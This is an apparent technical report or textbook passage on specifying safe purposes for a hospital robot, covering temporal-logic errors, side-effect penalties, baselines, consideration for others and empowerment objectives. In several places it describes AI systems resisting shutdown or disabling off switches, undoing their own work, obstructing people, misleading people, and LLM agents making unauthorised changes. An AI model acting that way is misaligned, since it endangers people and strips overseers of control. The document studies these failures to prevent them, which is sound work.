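This was a deliberate choice. An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving, and members of the public in workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, though they could readily describe the behaviour they associated with it. Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government rejected this because trials in Britain are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, and collision statistics are available only after the vehicles are on the road.

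The standard is still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Similar wording is spreading internationally. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules require these systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026).

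A verbal standard covers situations that nobody has written a formula for, such as a police officer waving traffic onto the pavement, but it relies on people agreeing about what a good driver would do. The Dutch vehicle authority narrows the disagreement for automated lane-keeping by defining a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

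Vehicles that behave like careful drivers aren't always as safe as careful drivers, though the British government also expects them to be. Careful drivers usually pull over after a collision, and the Cruise robotaxi was doing so when it dragged the pedestrian.

A hospital could use both kinds of standard. The robot's software can't work out when to brake from "as careful as a competent porter", so it needs a figure such as 2.1 metres. Experienced porters can then judge whether 2.1 metres is careful enough.

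### How people misread formulas

Someone has to check that a formula expresses what people want, which is harder than many engineers assume. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying the problem after two of them attended a talk on using linear temporal logic (LTL) to plan robots' actions. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

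They tested students on a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. When translating formulas into English, students in the main survey got 23% of answers wrong and researchers 15%. Translating English into formulas, as an engineer has to do when writing down a robot's purpose, was much harder, with error rates of 47% and 28%.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Suppose an engineer wants the medicine robot's drawer to be open only when a nurse is present, and writes "open → nurse". In LTL, a formula with no time operator applies only to the first moment of the run, when the robot is still in the pharmacy. The rule has to be G(open → nurse).

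About half the students in the main survey also forgot, when reading a formula with "until", that x U y requires y to happen eventually. Suppose the rule "the drawer stays locked until a nurse arrives" is written as "locked U nurse". The rule is then broken if no nurse ever comes, even if the drawer stays locked all night. The formula also doesn't require the drawer to be locked after the first nurse arrives, so the robot could drive off with it open.

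To check a formula, a person has to read it correctly and consider every run it would allow. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, some of whom knew formal logic. Each participant saw 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag played on a grid. For each case, they decided whether every plan that satisfied a signal-temporal-logic formula would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula.

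On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were especially likely to miss formulas that allowed a losing plan, which is the dangerous kind of mistake for a robot.

Neither plain English nor expertise solved the problem. Some formulas were presented as English sentences and others as decision trees. People preferred the English, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers claiming that such formulas are easy for people to interpret, and found that no paper had tested the claim on anyone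 except its own authors.

The experiment probably underestimates what a trained safety engineer could do, because the participants were all new to the task and a mistake cost them only a small payment. Even so, the game was far simpler than a hospital, and the opposing players never moved. A pharmacy manager's approval of a formula is weak evidence that it matches what the hospital wants. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of the behaviour a formula permits, or asking them to choose between several formulas instead of approving one.

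### Programs that write the formulas

Language models can now do much of the translation. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful systems, which questions the user before writing a formula in signal temporal logic. The system first looks for missing times, missing numbers and incomplete conditions. If a requirement includes the word "soon", for example, it asks how soon. It then looks for sentences with more than one possible meaning. To decide what to ask, it writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares the results with the original sentence.

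Fang and colleagues tested ClarifySTL on two collections of requirements and compared its formulas with reference answers. Its formula accuracy was 67.1% on the first and 70.7% on the second, against 52.8% and 57.2% for the best earlier system. They also generated sample runs and checked whether each run satisfied both the new formula and its reference, or neither. Even after the questions, this was true for only 82.7% of runs on the first collection and 84.9% on the second.

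Asking questions doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues also had five general-purpose models ask their own questions, without ClarifySTL's specially trained detectors. All five became more accurate on the first collection and less accurate on the second. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, rose from 40.1% to 45.7% on the first and fell from 55.4% to 54.7% on the second. These models are now old, and current ones may ask better questions. The people answering were also specialists with at least three years' experience of the logic, so a pharmacy manager might get worse results.

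The worked example in *ClarifySTL* shows how easily a mistake gets through. After the user has answered two questions, the requirement is that, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x₂ "will decrease 0.5" for the 30 seconds after x₁ first does so. The system's formula is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The interval in the second half starts at the beginning of the run, not when x₁ exceeds 0.2. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the formula restricts x₂ during a period that ended 70 seconds earlier. It also requires x₂ to be below 0.5 rather than to fall by 0.5. The user had answered the question about timing, but the answer was lost in the last step.

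Watanabe and colleagues' program learns most of the task from demonstrations instead of written instructions. It represents the task as an automaton and enforces safety rules at every step of the learning, rather than checking them afterwards. The automata it learned in their experiments never allowed unsafe behaviour. But somebody still has to state the safety rules correctly, and a missing G (the "always" operator) would do more harm there than in any other part of the purpose.

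Language models can also write reward functions, which closely resemble the drives in Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' system. Mistakes like those in the drives are probably harder to find in a reward function than in a logical formula. A program can check whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, as Greenman and colleagues did when marking many of their students' answers. If the formulas differ, the program can produce a run that satisfies only one of them. Two reward functions can contain different numbers and still lead to the same behaviour, so comparing their formulas reveals less.

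The pharmacy manager can judge such a run much more easily than a formula. For the two drawer rules, the run might show a nurse taking out the insulin at 9:02 and walking away, and the robot then setting off for the lift with the drawer still open.

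## Protecting what the purpose does not mention

A run like this reveals the mistake in the drawer rule only because somebody had thought about drawers. Most things a robot can damage on a ward do not appear in any rule. A side effect is a change the robot causes that its stated purpose neither requires nor forbids. Designers can limit side effects by telling the robot to leave certain things as it found them, or by deducting points for change in general.

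### Rules for leaving things alone

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a software robot that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. They propose two kinds of standing rule to prevent this. Under a *dont-disturb* rule, the robot must never make a given condition false. Under a *restore* rule, it may make the condition false temporarily, but must make it true again before it finishes.

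Let W₀ be the world when the robot receives its order, W_j the world after its j-th action, and W_n the world at the end. C is a condition with a blank in it, such as "door d is closed", and Cθ is the same condition with a particular door filled in. The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", and ¬ means "not". A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, however we fill in the blank,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then W_j ⊨ Cθ for every j.

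It satisfies restore(C) if

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then W_n ⊨ Cθ or goal ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The last clause allows a change that the goal requires, so a robot told to unpack a box doesn't have to repack it.

Both rules protect only what was true at the start. If a porter has already propped open a fire door, the temporal-logic rule "every fire door is always closed" is broken before the robot moves. The rule dont-disturb(closed(d)) doesn't apply to that door but still protects the others. Dont-disturb rules can't contradict each other, because a robot that does nothing satisfies them all.

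A dont-disturb rule overrides orders, so a robot that can free disk space only by destroying valuable files has to refuse. Orders override restore rules, however, because Weld and Etzioni think a user would rather have a task done untidily than not at all.

To protect the files, they use the rule dont-disturb(backed-up(f) ∨ exists(f)), where ∨ means "or". Before adding any action to its plan, the planning program checks each of the action's effects against each rule. Deleting a file called paper.tex, for example, would break this rule unless the file has a backup, so the planner has to respond in one of four ways.

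It can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true at the start, but here it wasn't, because paper.tex exists. If the action has the harmful effect only in certain circumstances, it can *confront* the threat by preventing those circumstances, but deletion always removes the file. It can *evade* the threat by making the other half of the rule true, which here means backing up the file first. Otherwise it must *refuse* the action and look for another way to free the space.

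The medicine robot can use all four responses. Suppose its rule is that every fire door is either closed or has a member of staff beside it, and its route to Ward 4 goes through such a door. If the door was already open when the order came, the robot can disavow the threat and drive through. If the door stays open behind the robot only when a latch is on, the robot can confront the threat by having the latch switched off. It can evade the threat by asking a nurse to stand by the door, or it can refuse to go through and take another route. If there is no other route, it doesn't deliver the medicine.

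A restore rule would suit a linen trolley that the robot pushes aside. The planner plans the delivery, then adds a clean-up goal for each thing the delivery displaces, dropping any goal it can't achieve. This method can miss a tidy plan, because the planner might choose a route on which the robot pushes the trolley somewhere it can't get it back from, although another route would have left the trolley alone. Weld and Etzioni didn't see this in the cases they studied, and they point out that most actions in kitchens and computer systems are easy to reverse.

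Their method assumes that the robot knows the initial state completely and correctly, that its actions always have the predicted effects, and that nobody else changes anything. None of these assumptions is true in a hospital. The last one causes particular trouble because the nurse beside the fire door will eventually walk away. The condition then becomes false although the robot has done nothing, and the definition does not distinguish a change she made from one the robot made.

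The rules also protect only what somebody has listed. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The hazard became known only after people in Asia began using the robots.

Some changes are a matter of degree, too. Weld and Etzioni point out that making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the question is how many. They wanted a rule that the robot should use as little of a resource as possible, but finding the most economical plan might require examining every plan that works. Later researchers accepted the extra calculation and scored side effects.

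### Deducting points for change

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of these proposals in one form. At each moment t, the robot receives

r(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b_t)

where r is the ordinary reward for the task and s_t is the current state. The *baseline*, b_t, is the state of the world against which the penalty measures side effects. The deviation measure, d, says how far the world is from the baseline, and λ sets how much deviation costs compared with the task.

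A simple deviation measure is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible change, however small, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead count how many states the robot can no longer reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the robot can certainly get there and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) If S is the set of all states, relative reachability is

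d(s_t, b_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

where the sum runs over every state s. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

Suppose a linen trolley blocks the corridor, and there are ten possible arrangements of robot and trolley, all reachable from the baseline. If the robot shoves the trolley into a corner, it can't get it out again, and six arrangements become unreachable. If it pushes the trolley to one side, only one does. The penalties are therefore 0.6 and 0.1. Shoving saves time worth 0.3 points, so with λ = 1 the totals are −0.3 and −0.1, and the robot pushes the trolley aside. Under the simpler measure, both moves would have a penalty of 1 if neither could be fully reversed, and the robot would shove the trolley into the corner to save time.

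Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by what the robot could still achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of extra reward functions, R₁ to R_N, which may be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward of type i that the robot could go on to collect after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

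λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose there are three extra rewards, for fetching blankets, carrying post and reaching the charger. If the robot waits, it could collect 10, 8 and 6. If it shoves the trolley into the corner, it could collect 10, 2 and 9, because the trolley would block the post room but leave the way to the charger clear. The changes of 0, 6 and 3 add up to 9, and the total for waiting is 24, so with λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty for shoving the trolley is about 0.25.

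A third of that penalty is for something the robot became better at. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses to discourage the robot from avoiding being switched off. A robot that expects to be switched off can achieve very little afterwards, so escaping the nurse who is reaching for the switch would greatly increase what it can achieve. If only losses counted, the robot could escape without any penalty.

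Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turn the penalty into a reward. They argue that side effects matter because people may want the robot to do something else in the same place later. The robot therefore receives an extra reward

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · E[γ^(N_i(s))]

where F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, N_i(s) is the number of steps it would take to complete that task from state s, and E is the average over chance events. β sets how much future tasks matter. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If γ is 0.9, a future errand that takes five steps contributes 0.59 before weighting. If the trolley is in the way and the errand takes ten steps, it contributes 0.35, and if the errand has become impossible, it contributes nothing.

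### Choosing the baseline

Any comparison with a baseline depends on which baseline the designer chooses, and a bad choice can make the robot behave worse than it would without a penalty.

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the ward as it was when the robot set out, which Weld and Etzioni's rules also use. But suppose a nurse is walking to the fridge to use the ward's last dose of a vaccine. Once she has used it, the robot can never return the ward to a state that includes that dose, so it loses points for something she did. It can avoid the loss by parking in front of the fridge, a behaviour called *interference*. The future-task reward causes interference even without an explicit baseline, because using the dose rules out every later errand that involves it.

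Designers can avoid interference by comparing the ward with how it would be now if the robot had done nothing since the start. The nurse would have used the dose in that world too, so blocking her gains the robot nothing. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method makes this comparison by replacing N_i(s) with the larger of N_i(s) and N_i(s′), where s′ is the state in the do-nothing world. An errand that would have become impossible anyway then contributes nothing, whatever the robot does. In a predictable environment, the method gives the robot the same incentives as relative reachability.

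However, the do-nothing world also lacks the good that the robot has done. Suppose its task is to rescue a box of vaccine left in a warm lift, where it would otherwise spoil. After the robot has brought the box to a cool room and collected its reward, it can keep incurring deductions for as long as the vaccine stays usable, because usable vaccine is a deviation from the baseline. The robot can stop the deductions by taking the box back to the lift. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

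Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing *at that step*. The robot receives one penalty for rescuing the vaccine, at the same moment as its reward, and the rescued vaccine then becomes part of the baseline. To catch delayed effects, the robot also has to predict what would happen afterwards if it did nothing more. Otherwise, it would receive no penalty for dropping a vase from a tall building, because by the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the robot did nothing at that step.

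This baseline also has a fault that matters on a ward. Suppose the robot opens a door to leave, and a confused patient could wander out through it. The robot receives a penalty for the predicted harm when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the patient wandering out, because that is what would happen if the robot did nothing, so the robot gets no reward for closing the door.

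| Baseline | Compares the ward with | Resulting fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The ward when the robot set out | The robot obstructs other people's changes |
| Inaction from the start | The ward if the robot had never acted | The robot undoes its own useful work |
| Inaction at each step | The ward if the robot had skipped its latest action | The robot has no reason to remove a hazard it has created |

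Because of the last fault, Krakovna and colleagues went back to inaction from the start in their 2020 paper. To prevent offsetting, they suggested rewarding the robot for every moment the task remains complete, such as while the vaccine stays cold. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh real damage. The reward also gives the robot a reason to resist being switched off, since it keeps receiving the reward after the job is done. In 2021, they still considered offsetting an unsolved problem.

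Weld and Etzioni's restore rule comes closer to what a hospital wants than any of these baselines. Under this rule, the robot must close the door, because the delivery doesn't require it to stay open, but the robot doesn't have to return the vaccine to the lift if the goal is to keep the vaccine cold. But a goal rarely states all the good consequences it is meant to have. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a diagram of causes and effects to work out which changes follow from completing the task, so that the robot keeps those and undoes the rest.

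Doing nothing isn't always harmless, either. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. A penalty that compares each action with inaction therefore wouldn't apply if the car spilled a passenger's coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A medicine robot can usually stand still safely, but not in front of a team running to an emergency.

### Tests on grids

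The main experiments on these penalties date from 2018 to 2020 and took place in simulated grid worlds. They are outdated as evidence of what robots can do, but they are still useful for comparing the formulas.

One world in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 tests was a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt. A hungry customer would eat the dish at the end of the belt, and the robot only had to reach a goal square. On a scale where 0 is the undesired behaviour and 1 the best possible, a robot with no penalty scored 0.8. With a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty measured from the starting state, it scored 0 because it took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. With either inaction baseline, both penalties led to scores close to 1.

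In a second world, the robot had to rescue a vase from the belt. With no penalty, it scored 0.98. With discounted relative reachability and inaction from the start, it scored 0, because it put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. A designer who added either penalty as a precaution would have made the robot worse.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests. The robot had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

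| Penalty | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| None | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Off switch, vase |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Off switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, inaction from the start | Vase |
| Attainable utility, inaction at each step, losses only | Off switch |
| Attainable utility, inaction at each step | None |

The full method passed every test, but it had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test, because it missed the delayed effect of disabling the switch. None of the five tests included a hazard like the open door, where the robot should undo part of its own work.

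In larger worlds, the robot has to estimate what it could still achieve. Krakovna and colleagues' exact future-task calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A small neural network that approximated the calculation reduced the number of boxes stuck in irreversible positions from 3 per run to about 1. With the network, adding a baseline also reduced the robot's interference in the sushi restaurant from 0.64 times per run to 0.05.

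*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled up attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Patterns of living cells fill a large grid, and the player can disturb them just by coming near. The player earned points for creating or removing certain cells but nothing for leaving green patterns alone, so damage to the green patterns measured its side effects. The penalty used a single extra reward, which a neural network produced by compressing each view of the game into one number.

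| Task | Side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about green patterns. But a much cruder penalty, which counted how many cells differed from the starting state, led to less damage and less reward on the removal task and on the creation task with more green patterns. Almost nothing in those worlds changed unless the player changed it. In a world where new cells appeared at random, which is much more like a hospital, the cruder penalty made the player wander about and usually earn nothing.

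The researchers also tested the players in their training worlds. When the penalty was too strong, the player stopped moving.

### Evidence from large models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the idea to large language models. Overman and Bayati replace the extra rewards with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default. They report that weaker overseers could restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned model on programming tasks. As it runs, their system also raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it after a good one. This is a reasonable way to set λ for a program whose mistakes do little harm, but a medicine robot would have to hurt or endanger somebody before it became more careful.

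Improvements in general ability have not eliminated the problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave eleven large models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for the best model to 25.9% for the worst, although the two completed similar shares of the tasks. Ambiguous requests caused many of these changes. Even when requests were clear, the models made an unauthorised change in 4.1% of the runs in which they did what the user asked.

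The tests used a third way of defining a side effect, though they didn't involve robots or side-effect penalties. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had permitted and counted every other change as a violation. This works for office software, where a program can list every change to a calendar. But a robot in a corridor moves air, makes noise and gets in people's way with every metre it travels, and nobody could list all the permitted changes.

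### Whether a penalty can recognise harm

A penalty measures how much has changed, which can be very different from how much harm the change does. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose control system loses λ points for each kilogram of waste. Suppose one reaction produces 100 kilograms of harmless oxygen, another produces 10 kilograms of poison, and both earn 50 points for production. The scores are 50 − 100λ and 50 − 10λ, so no positive λ makes the system prefer the oxygen. It chooses the poison when λ is between 0 and 5, and shuts down the plant when λ is above 5.

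On a ward, the penalty often misses the harm. After the 90-second run that frightened the patient with the walking frame, the robot can still go everywhere and do everything it could before, so relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-task reward would all penalise it very little. They would penalise it far more for wedging an empty trolley in a corner. The robot also cannot measure a change to something it does not represent. The South Korean vacuum cleaner mistook the woman's hair for dust, so a penalty would probably not have stopped it.

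Turner and colleagues reply in *Conservative Agency* that a penalty can be useful without detecting harm. They see writing a purpose as a process in which designers watch the robot, notice mistakes and correct the reward. The penalty only has to prevent damage that would make the correction useless, such as broken equipment. They argue that a robot that stays able to pursue many different goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down. As evidence, they point out that five random reward functions were enough to keep the robot from wedging the crate in the corner. In SafeLife, a single random reward function was enough.

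This is a good argument for protecting objects that the robot might need later. It is weaker for people, because the penalty protects what the *robot* can do. A broken trolley gets in the way of many errands, whereas a patient with a broken hip may get in the way of none. All the successful tests measured harms that also limited the player's options or changed the grid in a way that it could observe. (Some methods measure effects on other agents' prospects instead.)

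Another reply is to build what people value into the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more heavily than others in relative reachability, and learning the weights from human feedback. Designers using attainable utility preservation could choose extra rewards that reflect what matters to the hospital. Lindner and colleagues accept that this would help, but point out that designers would again have to write down values and could again leave something out.

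The robot could also learn from how people have arranged the place, since a vase still standing in a busy corridor suggests that people have been walking round it. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that this requires knowing how the surroundings behave, for example that vases break when people bump into them.

Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, had simulated robots learn the penalty itself from people's reactions. An action cost nothing if it was harmless, 5 if it did mild damage and 10 if the damage was severe, so breaking a vase on a carpet cost less than breaking one on a hard floor. The method assumes that people's feedback is immediate and accurate. (How a robot should ask which changes are allowed is a subject of its own.)

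For the medicine robot, a general penalty seems worth adding to protect trolleys, doors and supplies, because a mistake with these usually leaves the robot unable to do something it could do before. Its designers should still write explicit constraints to protect patients, including a limit on how fast it may pass somebody with a walking frame. They should also choose λ carefully, because Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may therefore go straight from a robot that never leaves its dock to one that does damage.

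## Taking other people and robots into account

A side-effect penalty does little to protect patients, because the robot can frustrate their aims without incurring the penalty. Patients also react to the robot, and one who is startled may turn back or stop using the corridor. Several robots together can cause harm that one alone would not. For example, four robots waiting for the lift can stop a bed from getting through.

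### A reward that includes other people's prospects

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to the robot's reward. In their main version, the robot works alone until it finishes, and then others act in the world it has left behind. A value function V gives the total reward that somebody can expect from a given state onwards. The robot doesn't know what others want, so it works with a list of possible value functions, each with a probability P(V). On an ordinary step it receives α₁ · r₁, where r₁ is the reward for its own task. On the step that takes it to its final state, s′, it receives

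α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over the list. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much the robot's own task and other people's prospects count.

Suppose the service lift needs a key, there is only one, and the medicine robot has it at the end of a round. Returning the key takes the robot 4 steps and saves a nurse 10. If the total loses one point for each step and α₁ and γ are both 1, returning the key changes the robot's total by −4 + 10α₂. The robot therefore returns it when α₂ is above 0.4. At 0.3 it would keep the key, and the nurse would take 10 extra steps to save the robot 4.

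When several people may need the key, an average can be high even if one of them loses out. Alamdari and colleagues offer three alternatives. A *worst-case* reward uses the lowest V(s′) given by any value function on the list, however improbable that function is. A *no-worse-than-before* reward replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the robot loses points for making people worse off but gains none for helping them. A *worst-off* reward averages over each person's possible value functions separately, then uses the lowest average.

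Suppose a nurse, a porter and a technician are equally likely to need the key next, and the robot can leave it in any of three places with the same effort. The table shows how many steps each person would need to fetch it from each place.

| Place | Nurse | Porter | Technician | Average | Longest | Average, ignoring improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hook | 12 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
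| Nurses' desk | 2 | 5 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 12.7 |
| Lift landing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11.3 |

The robot takes the key to the nurses' desk under the average reward, to the landing under the worst-case reward, and back to its hook under the no-worse-than-before reward. It also chooses the landing under the worst-off reward, because each person here has only one possible value function. The worst-case and worst-off rewards would score the desk differently if there were a 1% chance that the porter was in another building, 200 steps from the desk. The worst-case score would then be based on those 200 steps, while the worst-off score would still be based on the technician's 14, because the porter's average would be only about 7.

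These choices matter, and a manager who asks for a "considerate" robot has not yet said which one they want. The word is too vague in the same way as "urgent".

Because the robot is penalized for other people's losses only when it finishes, it can also have a reason never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if every step has a negative reward, γ is 1 and finishing is always possible. This guarantee would not cover a robot that earned points for each minute on the ward.

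### Keys and gardens in simulation

Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a grid world where two agents each had to build a box. Building one required wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory. When the first agent gave no weight to the second, it left with the key and the second agent could not do its job. When it gave the second a little weight, it returned the key on its way out. When it gave more, it carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory and left the key near the door where the second agent would enter. The two agents' combined reward was highest at a moderate weight, because beyond that the first agent took on work that the second could have done just as easily.

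In another version both agents worked at once, and the first received a share of the second's reward at every step.

| Weight on the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lost the first agent 1 point and saved the second 90, so a weight of just over 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. Above a weight of 1, the first agent waited and let the second use the key first, which only moved 8 points from one to the other. In this grid world, a small sacrifice prevented a great deal of harm. The same is probably true in many hospital corridors, although the grid world's designers chose its numbers.

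An agent that gives too much weight to one person's interests can hurt someone else. In a third example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the acting agent walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it loses 50 points building a fence, which forces the third agent, to whom it gives the same weight as itself, to take the long way too.

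### Where the estimates come from

All of this depends on the robot's list of value functions, and *Be Considerate* doesn't explain how to obtain a realistic one. It suggests watching the surroundings, simulating them or asking many people. Watching would work reasonably well for the key, since the lift's records show who uses it and when, but badly for a patient who wanted to walk to the day room and stayed in bed because of the robot, since she leaves no record.

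Even good estimates of how a robot affects people can be in different units. If a nurse loses minutes and a patient loses sleep, somebody has to choose weights to compare the two. Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem and don't claim to solve it. They also point out that a designer could set the weights to make the robot work against someone.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that needs less information. The robot has a list of things that other people might want to do and the conditions needed to start each one. It earns a reward for finishing in a state that meets those conditions. In the paper's example, a robot chef in a student kitchen should leave some milk for others and keep the worktops free of allergens. For the ward, the list might include walking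 to the day room, which a patient can start only if her doorway is clear.

The robot no longer has to know how much she values the walk. But somebody still has to think of the walk, and being able to start it doesn't help her if the robot blocks the corridor further along.

### Protecting people's power to reach their own goals

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) has the robot protect people's ability to reach almost any goal, without knowing or guessing what anyone actually wants. The robot needs a model of how the world works, a set of possible goals, and a model of how people would act if they had each goal.

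For each person h and goal g, let C be the chance that the person reaches the goal from the present state, discounted for delay. The person's power is

I_h = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. The number ζ is greater than 1, which makes reliable goals count for more. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, a patient who can certainly reach either of two rooms has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. A patient with a 50% chance of reaching each of four rooms has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

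The power of everyone together is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h)

where the sum runs over people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. Suppose ξ is 1, a nurse can reach eight rooms (3 bits) and a patient can reach two (1 bit). Then P is −log₂(0.125 + 0.5), or 0.68. If the robot parks where it opens up eight more rooms to the nurse but confines the patient to one, the nurse has 4 bits, the patient has 0, and P falls to −0.09. No gain for the nurse could make up for this, because P stays below 0 however many rooms she can reach.

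The full objective also covers future times and uncertain outcomes, and gives extra weight to those in which people have little power. The robot favours actions that score well on this objective but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one, because its model of the world may be wrong.

This objective, unlike a penalty that protects the robot's own options, counts a patient's broken hip as a large loss because she can then reach far fewer of her own goals. A brief fright hardly changes which goals she can reach, so the hospital would still need its limit on how fast the robot may pass a walking frame.

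A designer can still leave things out. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state in the robot's model fulfil at least one possible goal. One very broad goal that every state fulfils would meet this requirement, so a designer could still forget a particular goal, such as reaching the day room. And if the model doesn't distinguish a private conversation from one that visitors can overhear, no goal can be about privacy.

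Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in several small imagined situations. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, and it would usually divide resources equally. It would usually let people pause it, unless they relied on it heavily or were likely to pause it too often. But in most cases it would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. A hospital shouldn't accept that reasoning from a robot whose objective might be mistaken, and should keep the means of removing it outside the robot's control. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might sometimes mislead people about each other's behaviour when false beliefs would help them reach their goals.

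These are predictions from formulas. Heitzig and Potham leave large-scale algorithms and tests involving people for later work, and ask others to look for ways the approach could fail.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Their objective counts everybody. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found in simulation that a robot protecting only its user's power can take power away from others. One of their motivating examples is a nurse's robot that gets in a patient's way.

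A person's empowerment is how much their actions affect what happens next. Formally, it is the mutual information between the person's next few actions and the state that follows them. If a patient can turn left or right in the corridor and is equally likely to do either, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If a parked robot blocks the doorway she is standing in, so that she stays there whichever way she tries to go, she has 0 bits.

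Each simulated world was a five-by-five grid with walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often it did. Each row covers 100 layouts.

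| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Nobody instructed the assistants to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never needed to go there. In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise, whereas the empowerment-maximising one already allowed for random movement when planning.

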